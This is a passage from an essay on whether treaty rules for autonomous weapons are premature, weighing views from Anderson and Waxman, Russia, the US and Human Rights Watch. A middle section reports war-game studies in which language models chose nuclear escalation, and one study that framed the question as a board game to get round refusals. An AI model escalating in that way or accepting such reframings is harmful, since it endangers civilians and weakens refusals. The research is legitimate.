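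Anderson and Waxman argue that autonomy alone does not make a weapon fail the tests that reviewers apply, or break the further rule against weapons whose harmful effects nobody can control, such as a virus. An army that uses a lawful weapon must still distinguish combatants from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain, and take feasible precautions. A machine too crude for a city might therefore be lawful in a battle between submarines. Its owner could also program it to be stricter than the law requires, for example by never firing when it detects a civilian. So Anderson and Waxman ask critics to say how the present system has failed.

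At an early stage, nobody can meet the request for proof that weapons reviews fail, reasonable as it sounds, because a review cannot fail until someone submits a weapon. The most convincing proof would be a bad weapon that passed its review and went on to kill civilians, which is what early rules are supposed to prevent.

The evidence that reviews work is also thin. Anderson and Waxman, in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, say that Pentagon lawyers rejected blinding lasers in the 1990s and, reportedly, some cyber tools more recently, but their source is their own interviews. And since very few weapons are unlawful by nature, reviewers will usually have to approve a weapon with conditions on its use, which commanders then have to apply in wartime.

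Critics add that when a machine kills unlawfully there may be nobody to punish, because the soldier did not understand the program and the programmer did not know how the machine would perform in battle. Anderson and Waxman reply that criminal trials are only one way of enforcing the law of war, which mostly works by binding a whole side, through how it plans operations and the orders it gives its troops. That seems right about armies that want to comply, but this kind of enforcement offers little protection against a government that doesn't.

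Anderson and Waxman are much less satisfied with existing practice than Russia is. They want legal review to start while engineers are still designing the weapon, because afterwards "it may be too late". They also want new kinds of testing and want the United States to publish as much as it can about its standards. Russia said in its 2021 paper that a universal mandatory mechanism for legal reviews would be "superfluous". The best case for relying on weapons review thus assumes that states will make it stricter and more open, but Russia, one of the main states relying on it, opposes an obligation to do so.

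### Precision that might spare civilians

Anderson and Waxman hope that machines will misidentify fewer targets than soldiers do and use less force. A robot feels no fear or desire for revenge. It is also expendable, so it doesn't have to shoot first to protect itself. Faster attacks may also help, because once a target is identified, it has less time to move and civilians have less time to wander into the area. Their example is Libya in 2011, where NATO's piloted aircraft were reportedly too slow, and could not stay overhead long enough, to hit fast-moving vehicles accurately in towns, so the allies asked the United States for drones. In *Don't Ban Armed Robots in the U.S*, The New Republic's shorter version of their 2013 essay, they argue that it would be morally wrong not to seek such gains, and "especially pernicious" to ban research before anyone knows how large they are.

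The benefits of autonomous weapons are as hypothetical as the dangers, so anyone who dismisses the dangers as speculative should discount the benefits in the same way. Anderson granted that the advances "might or might not come about". The drones over Libya had human pilots, so the example shows the value of staying overhead for a long time but not whether machines choose targets well. *Confronting reality* (Acheson 2017) reported a warning from a panel of experts at the CCW in November 2017 that engineers were close to being able to build autonomous weapons but could not give them the judgment to comply with the law.

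Anderson and Waxman reply, with good reason, that if states ban even research, nobody will ever find out whether the benefits were real. This works well against *Losing Humanity*, the 2012 Human Rights Watch report, which wanted to ban development as well as use. It is less effective against the moratorium that Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, proposed in 2013, which would also have stopped testing, but only until states agreed on a legal framework. It has almost no force against a treaty that bans the use of certain weapons against people and leaves research and missile defence alone. The hope of greater precision is a reason to keep a ban narrow, but not to reject a treaty altogether.

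### Who would obey

Anderson and Waxman expect a treaty to have little influence on the states most likely to build autonomous weapons. An unlawful autonomous weapon is much easier to build than a lawful one, at least for use in difficult surroundings. They imagine a machine, designed in China or Russia and offered for sale, that shoots at anyone firing a weapon in a city and ignores bystanders. A state that had given up even research into autonomy might have no defence fast enough to stop it.

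The same objection could be made to most arms treaties, and Anderson and Waxman's own account of the history is less bleak. They say the ban on poison gas has survived "with very considerable effectiveness", although they regard the landmine treaty's success as very much an exception. Scharre and Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) says that a ban on all military uses of AI is probably infeasible, but that arms control may be possible in specific cases.

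Anderson and Waxman's own proposal also depends on other states caring about standards. They want the United States and its allies to develop informal ones, partly because using unlawful weapons would then do adversaries more political and diplomatic harm. If adversaries care about that harm when a standard is informal, it's hard to see why they would stop caring once the standard was in a treaty.

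Detection is a more serious worry. Poison gas leaves traces, but Anderson and colleagues argue that an observer can hardly tell an autonomous weapon from a highly automated one without knowing a lot about how its crew uses it, and that the owner can easily turn one into the other. A state could cheat with little risk of being caught, and its rivals, suspecting this, might cheat too. Any treaty that requires human control has to deal with this problem. But nothing suggests that cheating will be easier to detect once the weapons are common, so someone who rejects a treaty on these grounds now has no obvious reason to accept one later.

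### What states would learn by waiting

The claim that later rules will be better informed is the part of the argument most clearly about timing. As the previous section explained, waiting has value only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime, so it matters who would learn what.

Anderson thinks the lessons would come from legal reviews of actual weapons, which examine design, performance and reliability in detail. Lawyers and engineers would have to turn legal standards into testable, measurable requirements, which is hard to do in the abstract. Anderson and colleagues also see a political reason to wait, because they think states will comply with an agreement only if it largely writes down practices they have already converged on, and that formal negotiations begun too early "lock states into rigid political positions". This is partly a practitioner's judgment, since Reisner,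 the third author, once headed the Israeli military's international law department.

Carafano also expected driverless cars to supply "plenty of precedents", since they would probably be in wide use long before autonomous weapons were ready for battle. In the meantime he saw little risk, "since Terminators are still just movie characters". But the precedents would be of limited use, because an autonomous weapon has to select people to attack rather than avoid hitting anyone, and enemies will try to deceive it.

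The best objection to waiting comes from Anderson and Waxman themselves. In 2013 they called the "wait-and-see view" of autonomous weapons "shortsighted and faulty". They warned that designs would soon become hard to change and that the United States might lose its chance to influence what other states regarded as acceptable. A year later, they and Reisner described the opportunity to develop rules before armies fielded the weapons in large numbers as "probably short-lived".

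They distinguish norms from treaties, so they can call regulation premature and still consistently want talks about norms to start at once, informally, among the United States and its allies. Because nobody in these talks would claim to be making law, governments could speak more freely and change their minds. A treaty might come much later.

This position is coherent, but it depends on states sharing what they learn, and Anderson and Waxman admit that defence officials' natural instinct is to say little or nothing. If officials follow that instinct, each army may learn a good deal over ten years of waiting but share almost none of it with the diplomats who have to write the rules, and the weapons may become entrenched in the meantime.

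### How the reasons changed

Russia still calls rules premature, but its reason has changed since 2017. In November of that year, when the CCW's new group of governmental experts met, Russia said the main problem in the discussion was the "lack of working samples", according to Defense One's *Russia to the United Nations*. Russia acknowledged that there were precedents, but said they hardly justified preventive measures against a much wider and more complex class of weapons. Thubron's *Russia says an international ban won't prevent it building killer robots* also quotes part of the statement. Most states at the meeting disagreed with Russia. Acheson's *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?* (2017) reported that a majority already saw a legally binding instrument as the best option.

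Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, told Defense One that Russia's position was "a bit incongruous", because Russian companies seemed to be racing to develop the weapons that Russia said did not exist. Kalashnikov was already marketing weapons with autonomous targeting. Samuel Bendett, who studies the Russian military, was more charitable, saying that Russians themselves were unsure how AI-driven robots would work in battle. Both may have been right, since marketing a weapon is poor evidence that it works.

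Russia complained again the following April in *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions* (2018), blaming "speculative discussions divorced from reality" on the lack of working systems and of a common definition. But it also asked states to exclude existing highly automated systems from the definition, and it opposed any discussion of drones. The paper quotes a much broader definition used by Russia's own defence ministry, which counted as an autonomous weapons system any unmanned equipment, other than a munition, that performs military tasks autonomously, by remote control or by a mixture of the two. An American Reaper drone with a human pilot was a working example under the ministry's definition, but there might never be one under the definition Russia wanted in Geneva.

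By September 2021 Russia had dropped the complaint about missing samples from its paper for the talks. It now argued that existing law was enough, opposed a binding instrument and a moratorium, and called negotiations on rules of conduct premature. In its 2024 submission Russia repeated that such talks were premature and said it saw no convincing reasons for immediate restrictions. It also said it was "common knowledge" that autonomous weapons can be more effective than a human operator.

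Within about six years, Russia went from saying that the weapons did not exist to treating their advantages as common knowledge, and it opposed restrictions as premature throughout. Russia might reasonably say that it infers the advantages from the automated systems it already has, but critics may then infer dangers from the same systems. If there is enough evidence to say that these weapons can spare civilians, there is enough to start discussing rules for them.

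The United States gave a different reason. After 33 Latin American and Caribbean states called in February 2023 for urgent negotiations on a treaty, the State Department told Breaking Defense in March that it was "not the right time". It said that states still had basic disagreements about which weapons they were discussing and what problem they were trying to solve, so a negotiation would probably fail. It did not say that the technology was missing. It recommended that states first clarify how existing law applies, using a joint proposal that the United States supported. The department said states would need to do this work anyway to develop a treaty responsibly, and it urged treaty supporters to accept the proposal as at least an intermediate step.

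### What would end the prematurity

Anyone who argues that regulation is premature should be able to say when it would be timely, or at least what would have to happen first. In 2018 Russia implied that it was waiting for working systems and a shared definition. In 2021 and 2024 it named no event or evidence that would make negotiations timely. The US State Department named a condition, a shared understanding of the weapons and the problem, but the United States can keep that condition from being met by continuing to disagree.

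Anderson thought in 2016 that treaty talks were premature "by many years". He wanted states to gain experience with the weapons first and develop common standards, starting among friends and allies. A year later he and Waxman wrote of an "extended period of gestation" within states' militaries, after which a new CCW protocol might be necessary. In their 2014 article with Reisner, they went further, writing that states will probably need some international instrument eventually. Such an instrument could, for example, specify what commanders must know before using an autonomous weapon, or require every such weapon to have a kill switch. This is the most helpful answer that any of these advocates give. Still, they don't say how many states must agree on a standard, or who decides when states have converged. Without such a test, a government can call a treaty premature indefinitely, and nobody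 can show that it is wrong.

Some of the premises give reason to think the objection was never really about timing. If existing law is enough, or if the worst states would cheat, a treaty will be no more useful in thirty years than it is now.

Anderson and Waxman openly object to the substance of a rule that requires human control for its own sake. They want the law to be neutral between humans and machines and to judge both by their effects. Anderson called any requirement of human control that ignores effects "simply morally mistaken". More experience would not make them accept such a requirement, though it might persuade them to restrict particular machines that performed badly. When they call a treaty premature, they mean one that would write down good military practice. Russia has also objected to the substance of a human control requirement since 2018, insisting that each state choose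 its own forms of control.

The campaigners' central belief doesn't depend on evidence either. Many of them hold that only a human being may decide to kill, and they would presumably keep a ban even if machines killed fewer civilians. Anderson and Waxman reply that at some point human dignity has to give way if the machine saves enough lives. Testing will not settle whether saving lives can outweigh dignity.

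The American answer of 2023 fits this reading less well, because the State Department described a route to a treaty. It is unclear whether the United States meant to follow that route, since it was still blocking legal rules in November 2026.

### The comparison with cyber-weapons

Anderson's 2016 article is mainly about why campaigners demanded a ban on killer robots but not on cyber-weapons. As Anderson put it, nobody was running a campaign to "Ban Killer Apps". Yet cyber-weapons already existed, states had used them, and in several ways they looked more dangerous than autonomous weapons. Some could copy themselves and spread out of control. They could damage power grids, water systems and banks far from any battlefield, and the victim might not know who had attacked. A small team or even one person could write one. An autonomous weapon, by comparison, was a physical machine in one place,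 and Anderson expected it to need a strong industrial base. The cheap drones used in Ukraine have since weakened that last contrast.

He did not accept that people had ignored cyber-weapons because a ban would be impossible to enforce. A ban on autonomous weapons would also be hard to enforce, because they too rely on civilian technology and a state could sign a treaty and develop them in secret.

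Anderson offered several hypotheses. One was that many states could make cyber-weapons, so they had to consider what they would lose under a treaty. Only a few could make advanced autonomous weapons, which gave the others an interest in restraining those few. On this account, some of the others wanted time to catch up, and some simply wanted to hold back the United States. Anderson also thought that some European governments, protected by NATO, took up whatever cause the campaigning organisations had chosen, which for Human Rights Watch was robots.

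Anderson's most interesting explanation is that real weapons "concentrate the mind". Officials who had dealt with actual cyber-weapons knew how hard it was to define an attack, identify the attacker or enforce a rule. Governments therefore proceeded cautiously, discussing good practice without negotiating a treaty. Legal experts invited by a NATO centre wrote the *Tallinn Manual*, which sets out how existing law applies to cyberwar. Autonomous weapons remained abstract, so diplomats could discuss them through grand principles. Anderson concluded that states should be as patient with autonomous weapons as they had been with cyber-weapons.

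But the comparison with cyber-weapons can also count against Anderson. He thinks experience with real weapons will eventually lead to good rules. States had that experience with cyber-weapons, and it made them less willing to negotiate because, by Anderson's own account, they had come to understand what they would lose. Russia circulated a draft convention on information security in 2011, but states never adopted it. This reluctance is an example of Collingridge's power problem, in which many governments have a reason not to want a precise rule by the time they know enough to write one. In their 2014 article, Anderson and his co-authors mention cyberwar as a field where the law is "struggling to keep up". The World Economic Forum's *Should we ban weapons that don't even exist yet?* (2016) uses Anderson's phrase to argue the opposite, that states should not wait for "devastating uses to concentrate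 the mind".

Anderson could reply that states were right to do without a cyber treaty because existing law and expert manuals serve them better. That may be true, but it would make cyber-weapons an example of a weapon that needs no treaty, rather than evidence that waiting leads to a good one. This one case also doesn't show that states never restrict weapons they already have, since they did so with the treaty on anti-personnel mines.

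## The argument for acting before the danger is proven

People who want an early ban have to justify restricting a weapon whose harm nobody can yet measure. Human Rights Watch first made the case at length in *Losing Humanity* in 2012, when experts expected fully autonomous weapons within 20 or 30 years. The fullest statement is Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016), which answers sixteen objections and calls on states to ban the development, production and use of such weapons. The argument has five premises:

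1. The harm could be grave and hard to reverse.
2. Restriction becomes harder once armed forces depend on the weapon.
3. People know enough to state a rule, such as human control, without knowing the technology.
4. States will agree more easily while none of them knows who will gain.
5. Uncertainty about the harm does not justify delay.

### Grave harm and late control

Human Rights Watch predicts an arms race in which states field poorly tested machines to keep up with their enemies. One malfunction in a swarm could set off a large attack and a response in kind. The organisation also quotes an open letter from more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers, who warned that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for every significant military power to mass-produce. These are forecasts, like the forecasts of greater precision. The one about cost has held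 up fairly well, since small armed drones are now cheap and common, though many still have a pilot.

It is less clear what makes the harm irreversible. Deaths are irreversible, but artillery also causes them. Human Rights Watch also warns that civilians will die when armies send machines into situations the software can't handle, but engineers might later correct that fault. Its better argument is that the technology would be hard to eliminate once many states had it. Evidence about how weapons spread can support or weaken that argument, but not the moral objection to letting machines kill.

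The second premise mostly repeats the point about entrenchment, but Human Rights Watch adds that permitted uses tend to widen. Defenders of cluster munitions used to say that an army could lawfully drop them on a military target in an empty desert. But armies used them in populated areas of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. A rule that allows autonomous weapons only under the sea or in deserts might fail in the same way.

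Yet Human Rights Watch also cites the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions as proof that bans work. States adopted both late, so waiting doesn't always prevent control. Campaigners can answer that the United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty, so the late bans left out some of the states with the most to give up. All three did accept the early ban on blinding lasers, although they had much less use for that weapon. These cases support the claim that late control is harder and covers fewer states, but not Human Rights Watch's stronger warning that it would "probably already be too late".

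### A rule written before the weapon

Human Rights Watch wants a person to control each individual attack, because a programmer can't foresee every situation a weapon will meet after launch. States can adopt this rule, like a functional definition, without forecasting the technology. Human Rights Watch also argues that states don't have to define the weapon first, because negotiators have usually settled definitions last. The first draft of the 1997 mine treaty took its definition from an older protocol, and delegates were still debating it at the final conference. The talks on cluster munitions began with a commitment to prohibit those that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians", and delegates decided only at the end which munitions fit that description.

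The history is sound, but delegates at both negotiations could examine the weapon and count its victims. They were arguing about borderline cases in a familiar class of weapons. In 2016 Human Rights Watch believed that states shared a similar understanding of autonomous weapons, as lethal machines that did not yet exist and would lack human control. But states already used different terms for what the machines would lack, and they have continued to dispute human control and human judgment since. It is also awkward to define a weapon as one that does not yet exist, because a state can field it and then say that the definition does not cover it.

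The third premise holds best for a decision that everyone can identify, such as a nuclear launch. A rule requiring human control over every attack must also address missile defences. Human Rights Watch calls these "automatic" rather than autonomous because they follow a programmed sequence in a structured setting. This brings back the technical distinction between automatic and autonomous systems, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

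### Agreement before anyone knows who will win

Human Rights Watch argues that any military advantage from autonomous weapons would be short-lived, because other states would soon have them too, and that the resulting arms race would leave every state worse off. Goose (2014), who directed the organisation's arms division, similarly says in *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons* that governments came to see that their forces would be better off if nobody had blinding lasers than if everybody did.

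This reasoning works only if not knowing who would win a race also keeps states from being too confident that they would win. Suppose, for illustration, that the winner gains 10 and the loser loses 14. If each of two states has an even chance of winning, each would lose 2 on average, so both should prefer a ban. But a state that puts its own chance above about 58 percent should prefer to race, and two rivals can easily both be that confident.

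States were not equally ignorant, either. In 2014 Goose could already list forerunners of autonomous weapons in the United States, Britain, Israel and South Korea, and named China and Russia as other countries with advanced systems. The fourteen states that Human Rights Watch counted as supporting a ban in 2016 included Cuba, Pakistan and the Holy See, but no leading developer of military robots. The fourth premise was therefore weak from early on for armed drones. It might hold better for weapons run by AI far beyond human ability, although the United States and China presumably have a fair idea of who would get those first. One way for states to use their ignorance while it lasts is to agree now on a trigger rule, which takes effect only after a specified event.

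### What precaution requires

The fifth premise relies on the precautionary principle. Under its weak form, which comes from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not postpone cost-effective measures because full scientific certainty is lacking. Human Rights Watch applies this to weapons and finds all three elements: a serious or irreversible threat, scientific uncertainty, and cost-effective measures to prevent the harm. It points out that nobody has proved whether technology can solve the problem of distinguishing soldiers from civilians.

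The weak form rules out the argument that governments must do nothing until they are certain, but it doesn't establish what they should do instead. It also covers only cost-effective measures, and the two sides disagree about whether a ban would be cost-effective. Human Rights Watch says that the costs of negotiating and implementing a treaty would be small compared with the harm it might prevent. That comparison omits opponents' main worry, that a ban would give up weapons that might win battles or spare civilians.

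Human Rights Watch does answer them elsewhere. It says that weapons that keep a person involved in the decision to fire can use similar sensors, can be just as precise, and already keep soldiers out of danger. If so, a ban would give up very little. This answer was stronger in 2016 than it is now, because jamming in Ukraine has since shown how vulnerable remote control is. Human Rights Watch listed the ability to fight without a radio link among the dangers, since nobody could override a bad decision.

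Goose states a strong form of the principle, under which anyone doing something of uncertain safety must prove that it will not be harmful. Taken literally, this would prohibit every new weapon, since weapons exist to do harm. A more sensible reading would require an army to show that a new weapon endangers civilians no more than the weapons it would replace. But Goose also wants to ban development, which is open to Anderson and Waxman's objection to research bans. A moratorium on use that allowed testing would fit the strong principle better than the ban Goose derives from it.

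*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that precaution is already a general principle of international law and that, together with the right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. The paper acknowledges that lawyers still debate the principle's exact legal content. Even if the argument is right about extinction, it doesn't easily extend to a drone that might misidentify a truck.

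### Sunstein's objection

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle rules out precaution itself. A regulator who holds back a new drug protects some patients from side effects but leaves others to die of the disease, so the strong principle forbids both approving the drug and delaying it. Sunstein thought people overlook this because they focus on one risk and ignore the other. Governments have even defended preventive war as a precaution.

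Sunstein's objection applies directly to a weapon that might save civilians or kill them. If an army fields the weapon, it may kill people whom a soldier would have spared, but if states ban it, soldiers may kill people whom the weapon would have spared. Wars without autonomous weapons also kill civilians, and it's hard to see why those deaths should count for less because an older weapon caused them. That is so even if, as a campaigner could say, fielding a weapon is a new act and a ban only leaves things as they are. The objection is much less serious for the weak form, which allows governments to count the risks on both sides.

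In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Sunstein defended a narrower principle, limited to catastrophes. If the worst outcome is catastrophic and nobody can reliably estimate its probability, governments can reasonably take special measures against it, as long as these don't cost too much or create a catastrophe of their own.

This version of the argument doesn't cover most autonomous weapons. A drone that mistakes a farmer for a fighter does terrible harm, but so do other weapons, and a ban might lead to similar deaths. Governments therefore need evidence to estimate whether banning or allowing these weapons would lead to fewer deaths. The argument might cover cheap weapons that allowed a small group to kill many thousands, and fleets of drones that escalate a clash before anyone can stop them.

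Letting AI launch nuclear weapons is the clearest case for a ban under Sunstein's narrower principle, though a ban also carries a risk of catastrophe if, as defenders of automatic retaliation say, such systems deter a first strike. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. But a state can make retaliation credible in other ways, such as by hiding missiles in submarines, so it gives up little by keeping people in charge of launches.

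### How much evidence to ask for

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to write, calls the general problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities improve quickly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. According to the law firm Wiggin, specific policies are outside the report's scope. The report covers general-purpose AI, such as language models, but the dilemma is probably worse for weapons, because armed forces keep their test results secret.

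This problem resembles Collingridge's dilemma, but here the difficulty is that military AI spreads faster than evidence of its dangers accumulates. Governments can speed up the gathering of evidence by paying for tests or requiring reports.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) build on that possibility in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They first argue that industries have used high standards of proof to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer argued that the science of global warming was too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues print both statements, unlabelled, beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing a Californian AI bill, and invite readers to guess which is which. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British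 American Tobacco, who had helped run its campaign of delay and later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

This uncomfortable resemblance doesn't show that the demand is wrong. By 1965 researchers had strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and the US Surgeon General had said so the year before, but the tobacco companies disputed it. No such evidence can exist yet for a weapon that nobody has built, so a person who asks for it may be sincere. Early research on global warming and the ozone layer is a closer parallel, because scientists predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and their predictions prompted people to look for it.

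Casper and colleagues are more persuasive about why the available evidence misleads. Companies choose what to disclose, and researchers study the harms that are easy to measure. A run of successes also breeds confidence, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times before it exploded in 1986. The same problems arise with weapons. The army that wants a weapon usually runs the tests, and it can count destroyed tanks far more easily than dead civilians behind enemy lines. A weapon may also work perfectly in desert trials for years before anyone uses it near a crowd.

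Casper and colleagues base their proposal on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with a system, and process rules, which govern how they do it. They list fifteen process rules, including registration of advanced systems, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Such rules impose a relatively small burden and produce evidence needed for later decisions, so ignorance is a reason to adopt them. Casper and colleagues concede that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. A ban on autonomous weapons is a substantive rule, so their argument doesn't settle whether to adopt one early.

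The required evidence should therefore depend on what the rule costs. In the earlier worked example, an early rule costing 10 was worth adopting if the danger had at least a 9 percent chance of being real. If a reporting rule costs 0.1, and adopting it early averts only 1 percent more of the harm than adopting it later, it is worth adopting early at a probability of about 1 percent. A forecast too weak to justify banning a weapon can therefore still justify requiring governments to record what the weapon does.

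Armies would be harder to police in this way than companies. Casper and colleagues expect companies to behave better if courts and the public can read their records. But sovereign immunity protects governments from lawsuits over their weapons, especially in foreign combat, as Human Rights Watch explains. The European Union meets more of the fifteen goals than any other government Casper and colleagues assessed, but its AI Act exempts military systems. Military records would need other readers, such as parliamentary committees with security clearance or allies who plan to buy the same weapon.

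### Resilience as the alternative

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, by contrast, think policymakers should not act on speculation about disaster from human-level AI. Their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, which Casper and colleagues quote, says that estimating the probability of such a disaster is "not meaningful", because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* proposes resilience instead. Governments should prepare to absorb and repair harm from many sources, watch for harm as it appears, and avoid drastic restrictions that help only if one forecast is right. Restrictions can also make society more fragile, for example by leaving a powerful technology in the hands of a few companies.

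Resilience has an advantage when the danger is a weapon, because it works against people who ignore treaties. Shelters, air defences, jammers and emergency hospitals help against drones from any source. Hotlines between commanders can stop an accident from turning into a war. States can take all of these measures without agreeing on a definition.

But military resilience has problems that the civilian kind mostly lacks. A better defence encourages the enemy to build a better weapon, as jamming did in Ukraine. The people most at risk may live in a country too poor for air defences. And no society can count on absorbing a nuclear war. Acting on observed harm also requires somebody to observe it, which is difficult when the army that launched a drone holds the only record of why it fired. Narayanan and Kapoor set military AI aside in their essay, partly because so much of it is secret. Their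 case is strongest where harm is visible, limited and repairable, and the harm from some weapons is none of these.

Process rules and resilience are compatible. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to gather more evidence, so they would probably agree with Casper and colleagues on incident reports. The two groups differ on whether a plausible but unmeasured catastrophe justifies anything more restrictive.

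### Evidence from before first use

Some evidence about a weapon exists before it is used in battle. Engineers can list the ways it might fail. Goose cites a 2012 Pentagon directive that lists possible causes of failure, including coding errors, jamming, decoys, enemy hacking and unanticipated situations. Accidents with older systems also provide evidence. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft. To study AI that might advise leaders in a crisis, researchers have run war games in which language models play or advise national leaders.

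Payne, a scholar at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one.

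The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games and threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents escalated lesser choices by GPT-5.2 to all-out war the other two times. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when losing.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much more restraint with a different method. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, about half of them on escalation, and varied the country and the wording. Each model answered every prompt five times by choosing from a fixed list, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time. They chose to threaten nuclear use in 8 to 22 percent of answers, depending on the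 model.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because Payne measured how many games included nuclear use, while Jensen and colleagues measured how many individual answers chose it. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, two per turn. If models chose nuclear use 2 percent of the time at every decision, independently, it would occur in about 47 percent of games of that length. Differences in design probably explain much of the remaining gap. In Payne's games, threats built up over many turns, accidents escalated the conflict and one side had to win, whereas in the benchmark a model answered once and faced no opponent.

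The benchmark's more worrying result is inconsistency. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Jensen and colleagues used a setting that allows random variation, so some disagreement was inevitable, but an official who asked such a model only once would not see that its answers vary. The models also chose nuclear threats or use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because real states have different nuclear doctrines.

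Small changes in a prompt can matter even more. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear power facing an opponent that could not retaliate. The prompt described a leadership that expected to win and made no mention of civilians or ethics. In a scenario where a strike was unnecessary because the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of 30 English runs and in none of 30 Japanese runs. Adding an instruction to reason in English to an English prompt raised the rate to 93 percent. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37 percent. Five other models launched in most runs regardless of language.

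Touchent had presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. The launch rates may therefore partly measure how well a model plays a game that rewards launching. The game framing does not explain the effect of language as easily, since the strategic situation stayed the same. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity in a simulated crisis over Greenland. All eight models escalated more after prompts that emphasised coercion, and prompts that emphasised norms strongly reduced escalation. In Payne's study, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

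These figures don't show whether people would have done better. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compares six models with groups of students in the United States, using four exercises the students had already completed. The models chose the same action as the students in about 25 to 54 percent of decisions in the first round, but in only 16 to 33 percent in the second. Both the students and the models moved to more severe actions in the second round, and the models mostly justified theirs in terms of cooperation and stability. But students are not heads of government, and none of the exercises was a nuclear crisis. The results suggest that models can depart from human choices as a crisis develops, but they don't show that the models are more dangerous.

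Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, conclude from their own war game that calls to restrict language models in national security are "premature". They had one small model, Mistral-7B, play eight countries over 14 simulated days, and ran each condition ten times. Telling the model to think about de-escalation cut the average escalation score by 57 percent, and making its answers less random cut it by 48 percent.

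This is useful evidence that careful users can make a model more cautious, but it is weaker evidence against restrictions, because a user can leave the instruction out or write one that tells the model to win. Elbaum and Panter didn't measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims, so a leader under pressure might well prefer the original settings. Their result supports a light early requirement that armed forces use such instructions and test whether they work.

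War games can disprove assurances about AI models better than they can predict wars. Gemini's one deliberate choice of all-out war refutes any claim that these models would never make it. But no number of games can show how likely that choice is in a real crisis, with real intelligence reports and frightened officials who can ignore the advice. Jensen and colleagues limit their findings to the model versions they tested, and companies replace those versions often. They also note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of nuclear decisions, so the immediate danger is bad advice rather than a machine launching weapons. Games about national leaders provide almost no evidence about whether a drone can tell a soldier from a farmer.

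*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no arms control agreement on military uses of advanced AI models could realistically be enforced today, because no method can yet verify whether such a model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. This is a serious objection to a treaty that allows only "safe" models, but a weaker one to a rule that no model may order a nuclear launch. To enforce that rule, inspectors would have to check who or what can give the order, but would not have to predict the model's behaviour. Such checks would also be difficult, since no state willingly shows outsiders its nuclear command system.

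## Weapons restricted before they were used

States have several times restricted a weapon before anyone had used it in war, or after very little use. The first modern case was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which renounced exploding bullets weighing less than 400 grams. The Russian army had developed such a bullet to blow up ammunition wagons, and by 1867 it had a version that would explode inside a soldier. Russia then proposed that all states give the bullet up. The rule held fairly well, although air forces later fired small exploding rounds at aircraft.

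### Balloons and gas shells

In 1899 Russia asked a peace conference at The Hague to limit armaments and to prohibit dropping explosives from balloons. The delegates refused to limit guns, powder or military budgets, but they accepted the balloon ban without debate in the full session. *Aerial Bombardment* (Royse, 1928), a legal history, explains that they gave up almost nothing by accepting it. Balloons had been flying for 115 years, and hardly any commander had tried to bomb from one. Austria tried it against Venice in 1849, and the wind blew some of the balloons back over the Austrian lines. Armies did use balloons for observation, which the ban still allowed.

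But better aircraft were on the way. Count Zeppelin had begun his first airship, and the American scientist Samuel Langley was working on an aeroplane with $50,000 from the US government. The declaration, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) as *Declaration (IV,1)*, would have covered both because it extended to "other new methods of a similar nature". Russia wanted the ban to be permanent, but the American delegate, Captain William Crozier, asked for five years. According to the Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026), Crozier thought balloons were too inaccurate to be useful and might hit bystanders, but expected them to improve. A French general said that better balloons might one day become a "practical and lawful means of waging war". The conference agreed to five years.

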